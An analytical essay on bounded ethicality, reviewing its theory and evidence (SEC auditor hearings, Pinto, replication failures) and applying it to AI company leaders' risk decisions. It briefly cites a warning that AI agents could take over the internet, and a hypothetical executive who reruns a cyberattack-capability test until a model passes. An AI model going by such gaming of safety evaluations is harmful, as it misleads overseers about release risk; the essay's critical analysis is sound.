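# Bounded ethicality and the good intentions of decision-makers at AI companies

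## What bounded ethicality means

Bounded ethicality refers to systematic psychological limits that lead people to act against their own ethical standards without being aware of it. The concept comes from behavioral ethics, the empirical study of how people behave when a decision has an ethical side. Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji introduced the term in a 2005 book chapter, *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, to explain why honest people so often overlook their own conflicts of interest, in which a duty to judge fairly competes with a stake in the outcome.

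### The auditors' defence

One of their cases comes from accounting. American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside accountants audit their books, and each company picks and pays its own auditors. By 2000 the five largest accounting firms were also selling consulting to the companies they audited. According to Bazerman and Loewenstein in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, such services brought in up to 70 percent of revenue at some firms. An auditor who angered a client's managers could therefore lose far more than the audit fee. In June 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, proposed barring auditors from selling certain of these services to audit clients, and it held a public hearing in July.

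Joseph Berardino spoke there for Arthur Andersen, one of the five. He ran the firm's North American audit practice at the time and became chief executive only in January 2001, according to Frontline's *Joseph Berardino*, though Chugh and colleagues describe him as already chief executive. They also say he argued that auditors' professionalism and objectivity already took care of the problem. His written statement, *Testimony of Joseph F. Berardino on Behalf of Arthur Andersen*, relies mostly on other arguments: that nobody had found an audit compromised by consulting, that auditors who know a client's systems do better audits, and that audit committees (the board members who oversee the audit) could decide for themselves.

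Still, Berardino's testimony does rest on the thought that Chugh and colleagues attribute to him. In September, *Summary of Intended Testimony of Joseph F. Berardino and Gail Steinel* asked the SEC to leave questions of independence to "those best situated to take all the facts into account", meaning auditors and audit committees. Harvey Golub, who ran American Express, told the SEC that "ethics and principles, rather than rules and checklists" kept the auditors' conflict manageable.

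In November the SEC settled for much less than it had proposed. Auditors could keep selling consulting, with some exceptions, if clients disclosed the fees. Scandals followed at two companies that Andersen had audited. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, recount that the energy company Enron fell after cutting its reported profits by $650 million, and that the telecoms company WorldCom later corrected its own by $9 billion. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditors and executives.

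Chugh and colleagues probably oversimplify when they write that the auditors' faith in their own objectivity "carried the day" at the SEC and so contributed to the failures. Moore and colleagues, including Bazerman, attribute the weaker rule to lobbying, saying that the firms sharply raised their political donations and members of Congress pressured the SEC. In *A Temperate Peace*, Becker (2001), the SEC's general counsel, said that the threat from Congress had receded by November and that the Commission had preferred consensus from the start. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, hardly sounds persuaded in the transcript of the July session, the SEC's *Hearing on Auditor Independence* (2000), where he warned Berardino that if the SEC walked away and an audit later failed, "that's when the chickens come home to roost".

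Chugh and colleagues argue that professionalism offers some protection against deliberate corruption but "little immunity from the unconscious processes" that bias judgement. This reason for rejecting the defence does not depend on who won over the SEC. If an auditor who means to be fair asks herself whether the consulting fees have swayed her, she will honestly answer no. She would give the same honest answer if they had, so her answer is poor evidence either way.

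Bazerman had made this argument in person on the same afternoon that Berardino spoke. He and the economist George Loewenstein told the SEC that the existing arrangements made independence impossible "even among honest and well-intentioned auditors". When Bazerman added that the commissioners should apply the point to the witnesses they had been hearing, Commissioner Paul Carey replied that he had never met a witness without a vested stake. That was a fair reply, since the theory also applies to professors like Bazerman. Bazerman answered that he would probably lose work with the accounting firms because of his testimony. One witness also objected, in the SEC's *Summary of Intended Public Testimony*, that the proposal's claim about unconscious bias in auditors rested on a single published article.

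### Where the idea came from

The word "bounded" comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that the mind's computing power and the situation both limit human decisions. He called this bounded rationality. A shopper, for example, cannot compare every product on sale, so she uses a shortcut and picks one that is good enough. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that such shortcuts produce errors in predictable directions, and from then on "bounded" implied that decisions were biased as well as limited.

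Simon himself touched on ethics in 1983, in a passage that Chugh and colleagues quote at the start of their chapter. He observed that people who devote much of their lives to an activity come to think it more important than they did before they started. He did not consider this dishonest, but he added that this "perhaps makes it more insidious than if it were".

Mahzarin Banaji and R. Bhaskar made the link to ethics explicit in 2000, in work on stereotypes. They argued that ordinary memory, with its ordinary limits, leads people to judge individuals by their group, and that this is an ethical failure even when nobody intends it. Bazerman had been making a similar argument about accountants. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, which he and two colleagues published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, described auditors as biased without calling them corrupt.

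The 2005 chapter brought these lines of work together and extended them to ethical decisions in general. Simon had argued that people have limited time and attention. Chugh and colleagues added that people are also motivated to think well of themselves, and that their ethical errors tend to support that favorable view.

### The 2005 model

The model starts from most people's belief that they are moral, competent and deserving. Each part of this belief lets them dismiss a different worry. Because they see themselves as moral, they expect to resist an unfair gain. Because they see themselves as competent, they expect to judge correctly under any pressure. This is why, in one of the chapter's examples, a respected physician scoffs at the idea that a trip to Hawaii paid for by a drug company could affect what he prescribes. And because they see themselves as deserving, they assume they have earned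 any advantage they get.

Someone with all these qualities would be immune to a conflict of interest. So the person assumes that she is immune and does not look for the conflict's effects, and it keeps influencing her. She is also unlikely to discover the mistake later. Chugh and colleagues borrow here from the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who compared the self to a totalitarian state that rewrites its records and then forgets having done so. In *Bounded Ethicality and Conflicts of Interest*, a commentary printed alongside the chapter, Tenbrunsel connected this to ethical fading, her and David Messick's term for the process by which people stop seeing the ethical side of a decision.

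In Chugh and colleagues' account, people can recognise conflicts of interest in the abstract or in somebody else's situation, but they have trouble recognising their own.

They also distinguish visible conflicts of interest from invisible ones. Visible conflicts are the kind regulators and laypeople already think of, such as an auditor who depends on the client for future fees, or a bank that rates companies whose business it is seeking. The person knows about the stake and vows not to let it influence her. In an invisible conflict, she doesn't notice any competing interest, usually because it comes from loyalty to a group. For example, an employer who owes it to shareholders to hire the best candidate may sincerely believe in equal treatment but unconsciously prefer applicants of his own race. Favouring one's own group often feels like generosity, and other people reward it.

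Chugh and colleagues count professional roles and sides in a debate among the groups that can exert this pull. They even say that invisible conflicts pervade every decision involving the self. This is the weakest part of the chapter, because a conflict of interest that everyone always has cannot help anyone decide whom to trust with what. The idea is more useful where the pull is strong and someone can identify its direction.

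### Two later versions

In their 2011 book *Blind Spots*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel defined bounded ethicality more narrowly than Chugh and colleagues had in 2005. Chugh and colleagues used the term for limits on the quality of any decision with ethical import. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel use it only when a decision harms others and the harm is inconsistent with what the decision-maker consciously believes and prefers. An official who gives contracts to his cousins and thinks that a good man looks after his family can fall under the 2005 definition, because his decisions are poor by the standards of his office. He falls outside the 2011 definition because he is doing what he believes in.

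Five years later, Chugh and Kern (2016) rebuilt the theory in *A dynamic and cyclical model of bounded ethicality*, arguing that the original had described the phenomenon better than it explained it. In their model, a person's behaviour depends on how ethical she currently feels compared with the lowest level she can tolerate in herself. While she feels above that minimum, she gives ethics little thought and automatically fits each small lapse into a flattering picture of herself, so her conduct gradually gets worse. If something pushes her below the minimum, she begins to think deliberately about right and wrong and tends to behave better. Once she feels all right about herself again, her conduct starts to worsen as before.

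They illustrate this with a sales manager who must send investors a forecast on a morning when one large customer may cancel and a new one may buy. If she feels fine about herself, she sees the forecast as a business decision and is more likely to submit an aggressive figure. If a reminder that padding forecasts is unacceptable has just unsettled her, she is more likely to report the possible cancellation. People can also relieve the discomfort more easily, by changing how they think about their conduct instead of changing the conduct. A manufacturer can feel ethical again by making a product safe, or by printing a warning on it and reasoning that any injury is the customer's own fault.

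Chugh and Kern widened the concept to cover good behaviour as well as bad, and intended acts as well as unintended ones. They also hold that people's view of themselves shapes ethical decisions more than self-interest does. Their model implies that people have the most blind spots when they feel most secure in their own goodness. But Chugh and Kern built the model from other researchers' findings and did not test it as a whole.

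### Three conditions

For judging a particular person's conduct, the definition in *Blind Spots* is the most useful of the three. It holds people to standards they already accept, so a critic need not first win an argument about ethics. Together with the 2005 emphasis on systematic error, it yields three conditions:

1. The act breaks the person's own ethical standards.
2. The person does not see that it does.
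3. A systematic psychological process explains why she does not see it.

Chugh and colleagues come close to such a checklist when they describe decision-makers as "neither ethical, nor randomly unethical, nor fully aware of their unethicality". Bazerman and Tenbrunsel do not set one out.

Now imagine four executives at four AI companies. Each releases a model that later helps criminals to shut down a hospital's computers.

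- Ines saw test results showing the danger and told her board that the tests were clean. She thinks lying is wrong and knows that she lied, so the second condition fails.
- Walter lied to nobody. He put the chance of serious harm at one in twenty, thought it wrong to expose strangers to that for money, and went ahead because a rival was about to launch. He too knew what he was doing.
- Priya also put the chance at one in twenty, and considers that a fair price for the medical research the model will speed up. She would say the same of a competitor's model. Her critics may find this appalling, but their quarrel with her is about ethics, and the first condition fails.
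- Joel would never have released the model had he known. A contractor had sent him the results for a different one. He acted against his own standards without seeing it, but the explanation is a mislabelled file, so the third condition fails.

None of these is a clear case, though more detail could make some of them clear. Walter may have started at one in five and talked himself into a lower number. Priya may have formed her view of acceptable risk only after she received her shares. Joel may have skipped a check he would have made on unwelcome results, which would be motivated blindness, the failure to notice what it is against one's interest to notice.

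A clear case of bounded ethicality needs a standard fixed in advance. Suppose that Hannah, who runs a fifth company, writes a rule that no model can be released unless it scores below a set limit on a test of how much it helps with cyberattacks. When a rival keeps repeating a failed test until its model passes, she sincerely calls this reckless. Months later, her own model scores above the limit two weeks before a launch on which the company's next round of funding depends. She asks whether the testers set the test up properly. They find a small flaw and run the test again, but the score is still too high. She asks for one more run. This time the score falls just under the limit, and she approves the release without asking about the setup.

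If a friend asked, Hannah would say that she had followed the evidence, and she would believe it. Yet she questioned the bad results and accepted the good one, which raises the chance of approving a model that should fail. Suppose such a model has a one-in-five chance of passing any single run by luck. Someone who allows up to three independent runs and stops at the first pass will approve it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Hannah's case meets all three conditions. Her rule and her remark about the rival establish her standard, she is sincere, and the pattern in her questions matches a well-known process, self-serving bias, which is the tendency to read evidence and fairness in ways that favour oneself.

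We can know Hannah's thoughts only because she is invented. Bazerman raised this difficulty at the SEC's hearing when he discussed Phar-Mor, a drugstore chain whose auditors had missed $985 million in overstated earnings. He said that nobody could know whether the responsible partner had been dishonest without access to the man's mind. He compared the problem to smoking, where we know that cigarettes have killed people and "we just don't know which ones". If he is right, bounded ethicality supports predictions about many people in a given position much better than it supports a verdict on one of them. That also makes the idea hard to refute in any single case, and Berardino had some reason to object to a rule built on what he called "hunches".

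Bounded ethicality matters for AI because the companies that develop the most capable models largely decide for themselves which risks to accept. They build the models, run or commission many of the tests, and judge whether the results are good enough for a release. The people making that judgement often own shares in the company, which is a visible conflict of interest. Many have also spent years on the work, which creates the subtler kind of conflict that Simon described. Outsiders who worry about this are often told that the leaders are sincere and take the dangers seriously. That may well be true, and it is a reasonable answer to someone who suspects that Ines or Walter is in charge, but it doesn't address the worry that Hannah is, because she is sincere too.

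## The psychological processes and the evidence for them

Hannah is invented, so the case for worrying about real people like her depends on what psychologists have observed. Writers on bounded ethicality rely mainly on four processes: people overrate their own objectivity, overlook the ethical side of a decision, fail to notice things when noticing would harm their interests, and wrongly predict how they will behave. The evidence is much better for some processes than for others, and one of the field's best-known experiments used fabricated data.

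### Self-serving bias and the illusion of objectivity

Self-serving bias rarely feels like bias, because there is usually a respectable argument for one's own side. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment on fair pay by David Messick and Keith Sentis. Participants were told that one person had received $25 for seven hours' work, and were asked how much a second person should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 among participants told that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 among those told that the other person had. An equal hourly rate would give $35.71 and equal total pay would give $25, so both groups could appeal to a principle of fairness, and each leaned towards the one that favoured it.

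Babcock and colleagues then studied the bias in a mock lawsuit. They paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 claim over a road accident and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. A judge had awarded $30,560 on the same file, and students were rewarded for guessing the award accurately, so nobody gained by exaggerating. In 26 of the pairs, plaintiffs still guessed about $21,800 more than defendants, and nine pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in his or her own case, and the gap fell below $5,000, with only one pair failing to settle.

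In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein told people about the bias, but this did not reduce it. The participants expected their opponents to be biased and thought themselves immune. This fits what David Armor called the illusion of objectivity. Chugh and colleagues report that in his five studies, about 85 percent of participants rated themselves more objective than their average peer, and still did so after learning about the illusion. Some of them were presumably right, so the figure doesn't show that any particular person was mistaken. But the general tendency to rate oneself above average is among the most reliable findings in psychology. Ethan Zell and colleagues (2020), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, found it across studies with more than 950,000 participants.

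Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran the experiments closest to a real conflict of interest. They gave five cases of aggressive accounting to 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the others. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Berardino's firm, after its conviction and collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

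The effect is modest, about one extra approval in every twelve decisions. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 27 if the client's identity made no difference. When the auditors calculated the proper figures themselves, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Moore and colleagues found a much larger effect among people recruited through newspapers and campus flyers to advise either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value and earned $3 extra if they came close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee seemed as biased as those who shared in the client's gains. If so, loyalty to a client can distort judgement even when the adviser has no financial stake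 in the outcome. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

The advisers were partly aware of their bias. Asked how biased they had been on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 4.6. But when they estimated the bias in dollars, the shifts that the two sides admitted to added up to about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap. They therefore don't fully fit the definition of bounded ethicality, which describes people who don't see what they are doing. This may not matter much in practice, since someone who corrects only for the bias she admits to would keep most of it.

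Bazerman and Tenbrunsel oversold this work in their 2011 op-ed *Stumbling Into Bad Behavior* (available online at Almendron). They wrote that professional auditors had produced "similar results" to the students, but the auditors had done a different task and shown a smaller bias. Self-serving bias still has the firmest support of the four processes. Separate teams have found it with different tasks, including some in which people were paid to be accurate.

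### Ethical fading

In ethical fading, a person may judge the facts correctly but never ask whether an act is right, because she is thinking about its cost or the deadline. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, list four things that contribute to this: euphemisms, a gradual slide from one decision to the next, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of a person's view of herself.

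The main experiments are in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (1999), in which Tenbrunsel and Messick report three studies of how penalties affect cooperation. In one, participants ran a factory in an industry that emitted toxic gas and had agreed to use costly equipment to limit it. Some faced a small fine for breaking the agreement and others faced none. The people who faced the fine cheated more, contrary to what economists would expect. The fine also led them to see the choice as a business decision, while those who faced no fine tended to see it as an ethical one. The third study supported the claim that how people see a decision affects whether they consider the size of the penalty at all.

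Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar outside the laboratory in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled. But the parents may have learned only that the penalty for lateness was small. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson likewise found that weak punishment can reduce cooperation in a game about wages and effort, and that the harm disappears when the punishment is stronger. They attribute the harm mostly to employers who offered lower wages and designed their punishments badly. Ethical fading is therefore only one of several reasons that weak penalties can backfire.

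Researchers have also stretched the idea to cover results that have simpler explanations. In a 1998 experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their position more often than those who could win $1. The obvious explanation is that people lie more when they can win more money. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) suggests that the larger prize may have made the ethical side of the choice fade. The experiment does not show whether negotiators forgot about honesty or remembered it and wanted the money. The paper also cites Kern and Chugh, who found that negotiators facing a loss were more willing to lie only when they were short of time. This suggests a quick, automatic response, but people can lie quickly and still know that they are lying.

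The standard illustration, which Bazerman and Tenbrunsel use in *Blind Spots*, is the Ford Pinto, a small car introduced in 1970 whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In the usual telling, Ford knew about the danger and calculated that repairs would cost more than the deaths. The calculation does exist, and it compared $137 million for an $11 part in 12.5 million vehicles with $49.5 million for 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burnt-out vehicles. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel suspect that few of the executives thought they were acting unethically, because they saw the choice as purely a business one.

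Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rebutted much of this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford's staff wrote the memo for federal regulators in 1973, when the Pinto had already been on sale for years. It concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, covered the whole American car industry, and used the regulators' own value for a human life. The memo therefore cannot show how Ford decided to sell the car.

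Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford from 1973 to 1975, gives better evidence in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). He had reports of Pintos catching fire and voted against a recall. He writes that he did not see an ethical problem at the time, though he later came to think he should have pressed for a recall. Gioia has an obvious reason to prefer this account, and he wrote it nearly twenty years later. But he drove a Pinto himself and then sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had thought he was concealing a deadly defect.

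### Motivated blindness and the gradual slide

People can miss unwelcome facts by holding them to a higher standard of proof. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) with a sham medical test. Students put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly detected an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Students who believed this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test, much as Hannah did. Some of that caution was reasonable, since a student who feels well has grounds to doubt a result indicating that she is ill. Hannah could likewise argue that her months of work with a model gave her grounds to doubt a bad result.

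Rees and colleagues give the real example of investors who recommended Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund. One trader recalled that everyone knew the fund's steady gains were statistically impossible, and added, "You'd stop yourself from wondering." Rees and colleagues treat this as ethical fading, but it looks more like motivated blindness. It is also a doubtful example of unawareness, because the trader noticed the problem and then chose not to pursue it.

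People also seem more willing to accept an unfair advantage when somebody else proposes it. Kristina Diekmann and colleagues found in 1997 that MBA students called an unequal split of resources fair when it favoured their own division, even when it gave them more than they had originally thought appropriate. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues argued that auditors are vulnerable to this bias because they only have to approve the client's figures. The 2010 experiment gave some reason to doubt this argument, because requiring half the auditors to work out their own answer before they saw the company's made no detectable difference.

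The 2006 article also describes how an honest auditor might slide into fraud. In the first year she accepts a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. In the third she approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth she and the client are covering it up. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about Andersen and Enron. If it is right, bounded ethicality explains only the early years, because an auditor who is hiding her past decisions knows that she is doing wrong.

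Experiments on whether people slide into misconduct gradually have had mixed results. Francesca Gino and Bazerman reported in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009) that people who checked others' estimates of the money in a jar were more likely to accept inflated figures when the inflation grew slowly. David Welsh and colleagues found in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) that people also cheated more when the temptation grew in steps. But in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that more people in a bribery game committed serious corruption when the chance came all at once than when it came gradually. A single large bribe may be easier to excuse than a series of small ones. Some people probably do slide into misconduct gradually, but there is no good reason to think this is the usual route.

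### Wrong forecasts of one's own conduct

People tend to think about their principles before a decision, but about what they want and what is practical when they have to make it. Rees and colleagues describe this as a contest between a "should self" and a "want self", which would explain why people expect to behave better than they do.

*Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (Woodzicka and LaFrance, 2001) is the best-known study on this point. The researchers asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 16 percent said they would leave. The researchers then advertised a research job and put the same questions to 25 applicants, who believed the interview was real. None refused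 to answer, and none left. About a third politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, and most of those waited until the end.

Only 2 percent of the women who imagined the interview expected to be afraid, but 40 percent of the applicants reported some fear. The more afraid the applicants were, the less likely they were to confront the interviewer. So the forecasts were wrong partly because the women did not foresee how the situation would feel.

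The study has two weaknesses as evidence for bounded ethicality. The forecasters and the applicants were different people, and the women had suffered misconduct rather than committed it. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning avoided both problems in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000). They asked Cornell students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity drive. Eighty-three percent said they would, but 43 percent of the same students later did. The students predicted that 56 percent of their peers would buy one, so they were much more accurate about other people than about themselves.

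But people can also expect to behave worse than they do. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Rimma Teper and colleagues gave students a mathematics test on a computer that would reveal the answers if they pressed a key. These students cheated less than others predicted they themselves would in the same position. Strong feelings seem to explain both errors. Fear made the job applicants more compliant than expected, and the nervousness that came with real temptation apparently made the students more honest.

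### Fraud and failed replications

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Gino, Dan Ariely and Bazerman published a paper that seemed to offer a cheap way to reduce everyday dishonesty. They reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before answering, instead of at the bottom. The most striking evidence came from more than 13,000 car-insurance policies. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10 percent more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums. Several government agencies adopted the idea.

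In 2020 the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that the effect did not appear in six new experiments with nearly 5,800 people. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists check published research, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. In those data, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Ariely, who had supplied the data, denied fabricating them, and the journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023 Data Colada reported signs of tampering in another of the paper's studies, whose data Gino had handled, and in three more of her papers. Harvard concluded that she had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data.

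In *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025), his fullest account of his own part in this, Bazerman writes that the mileage figures looked implausible to him when he first read the combined paper in 2011. He says he asked about them more than once before accepting his co-authors' explanations. He did more than many co-authors would have, but he also had a stake in being reassured, and he had spent years studying how such a stake affects judgement.

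In a related 2008 study, Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported that students cheated less on a puzzle test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a repeat of the experiment in 25 laboratories and did not reproduce the result. In their main analysis, students who had a chance to cheat claimed slightly more solved puzzles after trying to recall the commandments than after a neutral task, but the difference was close to zero.

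These failures weaken the claim that a small reminder makes people notice the ethical side of a decision and behave better. Chugh and Kern's 2016 model relies on something like this claim in its example of a sales manager who becomes more honest after a reminder about padded forecasts. The failures also weaken the work on ethical fading, though less directly. The 1999 experiments on fines used neither signatures nor commandments, but if fading were easy to reverse, some of these reminders should have worked. Gino's record is a reason to set aside the jar experiment until others repeat it, although Data Colada's 2023 reports did not concern it. Rees and colleagues cite several of her papers in their account of fading.

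The 2005 chapter has a different weakness. Chugh and colleagues rest much of their case for invisible conflicts of interest on the Implicit Association Test, which Banaji helped to develop. The test measures how quickly people pair words and pictures, such as black or white faces with pleasant words, and researchers take differences in speed as signs of unconscious preference. Frederick Oswald and colleagues (2013) combined studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of only about 0.15 between test scores and behaviour, so the scores account for roughly 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. The test's defenders reply that small biases add up over millions of decisions. That may be true of a society, but it does little to support a claim about what is distorting one executive's judgement.

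The chapter also relies on John Bargh's work on automatic behaviour. One of his most famous results was that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues did not reproduce it when they repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing. Psychologists have much better evidence that a word can briefly speed up the recognition of related words, but it is doubtful whether such effects extend to important conduct.

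Bounded ethicality would still have support without the studies that use reminders or reaction-time tests. Babcock's mock lawsuits, Moore's research on advisers and the flower sale at Cornell use neither, and together they support the central claim that people misjudge their own fairness and conduct. They do not support the 2005 chapter's broader claim that the unconscious mind steers nearly every decision involving the self.

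### Students, small stakes and executives

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who stood to gain a few dollars or a better grade. They lasted an hour or so, while a real conflict of interest can last for years. Few of the experiments tested whether participants had broken their own standards, which the definition of bounded ethicality requires. The auditors came closest to being senior professionals making decisions in their own field, but the companies they judged were imaginary.

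Evidence from actual work is mixed. Babcock and colleagues cite field research in which experienced negotiators of teachers' contracts showed self-serving bias. Moore and colleagues cite ample research that gifts from drug companies affect doctors' prescriptions, though doctors strenuously deny it. But in the same article, Moore and colleagues concede that researchers dispute whether consulting fees made real audits worse, the question before the SEC in 2000.

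None of these experiments tested executives making decisions about catastrophic risk. Such a decision differs from a mock lawsuit in ways that could make self-deception either more or less likely. An executive with a fortune and a life's work at stake has a stronger motive to deceive herself than a student with $3 at stake, but she also has a stronger reason to be careful, because her decision could kill people. Her lawyers, engineers and board might catch her mistakes, though many of them may own shares too. The students could learn the judge's award within the hour, while she may get no clear sign that she was wrong until the harm has happened.

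## The argument against relying on good intentions at AI companies

Critics who apply this research to AI companies have to reason from other people's behaviour to that of executives. The argument has four premises:

1. People with a stake in a decision tend to misjudge their own conduct without noticing.
2. The leaders and staff of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, have strong stakes: money, status, a mission, and the belief that theirs is the careful company.
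3. Sincerity does not remove the bias, and neither does knowing about it.
4. People outside the companies would bear much of the harm from a mistake, and some of that harm might be irreversible.

If all four are true, the sincerity of these people is not a good enough reason to let them decide alone which risky practices to accept. A risky practice here is a way of training, testing or releasing AI that has a recognised chance of seriously harming outsiders.

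### Who makes the argument

Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, applied the term "bounded ethicality" to people who build AI, but most later writers describe something similar in other words. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, comes close to the concept in a blog post from about early 2025. Its writers ask why AI companies were racing each other less than two years after their leaders had signed a public warning about extinction. They answer that incentives sometimes "overwhelm moral constraints" and refer readers to a video on self-serving bias.

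Their most striking example is a senior employee at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would end life as we know it at 50 percent, and explained that in the meantime he got "to have a nice house and car". But if he meant it, he knew what he was doing, so this is not a case of bias, and he resembles Walter more than Hannah.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a study based on interviews with nine AI practitioners, attributes some ethical failures to mental shortcuts and pressure at work. The practitioners described how deadlines and vague policies weakened their intentions to design systems responsibly. The study concerns algorithms that treat people unfairly, not catastrophic risk. Because the participants had noticed the pressure they described, their accounts are weak evidence for a bias that people do not notice.

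### The stakes

The most obvious stake is financial. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026. In August, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described OpenAI as heading for its own listing. Bad news about safety at such a time could cost shareholders a lot.

Motives other than money may matter more. Replying to a forum post called *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, leogao, an OpenAI employee, guessed that many senior staff no longer work for money but want to achieve something great in machine learning or help shape the future. This doesn't necessarily make them more trustworthy, since Moore's advisers seemed just as biased on a flat fee, and Simon's remark about people who overrate their life's work was about devotion rather than pay.

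An executive would suffer in a catastrophe too, but she would receive a large share of the gains if a gamble succeeded and bear a tiny share of the harm if it failed.

### Leaders who warn about the danger

The leaders of these companies talk about catastrophe more than almost anyone, so it is fair to ask what they could be blind to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the next tier of risk was "actually AI companies themselves" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). That September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and called on the industry to slow down.

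Amodei clearly sees the danger, but he may not see how far his position affects his judgement of his own company. Someone can believe that AI companies are dangerous and still think too well of the one he runs, just as Armor's participants learned about the illusion of objectivity and still thought themselves more objective than their peers. Amodei takes some care to avoid this. He wrote that less severe incidents than OpenAI's had happened at Anthropic, and that every company should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that "in my view our track record validates the overall strategy". He may be right, but the experiments give most reason to discount this kind of self-assessment.

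Amodei also held many of his views before he co-founded Anthropic. He was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he had shares in the company, so the shares cannot have caused his concern. By his account, he also believed before Anthropic existed that a careful company could reduce the overall risk, though he had already worked in AI for some years by then. But he could not have concluded that the plan had worked until after the company was founded.

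Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". There is no reason to doubt that he means it, but the promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds, and the bias, if they have it, would make them slower to do so.

### If a worse company would take its place

Many employees believe that if their company failed, a less careful one would gain its power. One commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* thinks this may well be correct, but finds it worrying that "so many people in so many different AI companies" believe it.

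If the staff of every AI company believe their company is more careful than whatever would replace it, they can't all be right when the power stays among the same companies. Suppose there are three, with levels of care *a*, *b* and *c*, and that when one fails the other two share its business equally. For every company to be more careful than its replacement, *a* must be greater than (*b* + *c*)/2, *b* greater than (*a* + *c*)/2, and *c* greater than (*a* + *b*)/2. Adding these inequalities gives *a* + *b* + *c* > *a* + *b* + *c*, which is impossible. So the staff of at least one company are wrong, though they may be as confident as the others. All three could be right if a reckless newcomer would take the business instead.

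Even when the belief is true, it is a better reason to stay in business than to take any particular risk. Hannah may well run a better company than her rival does, but that gives her no reason to repeat a failed test until the model passes.

### Biased critics and sound decisions

Regulators and critics have stakes as well. Ethics Unwrapped notes that American states compete for technology companies, more often by removing rules than by adding them. A critic who has built a reputation on warnings will find it hard to admit that those warnings were exaggerated.

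The critics' own bias is a good reason not to hand them the decision. It is a weaker reason to leave it with the companies, since we don't let a defendant decide his own case merely because the plaintiff is biased too. But taking the decision away from the companies helps only if somebody else would make it better. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees "many huge problems" with letting the government block dangerous models, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh their own risks in the public's interest. Research on bias cannot settle whether he is right, because the answer depends on how well a particular government would do the job.

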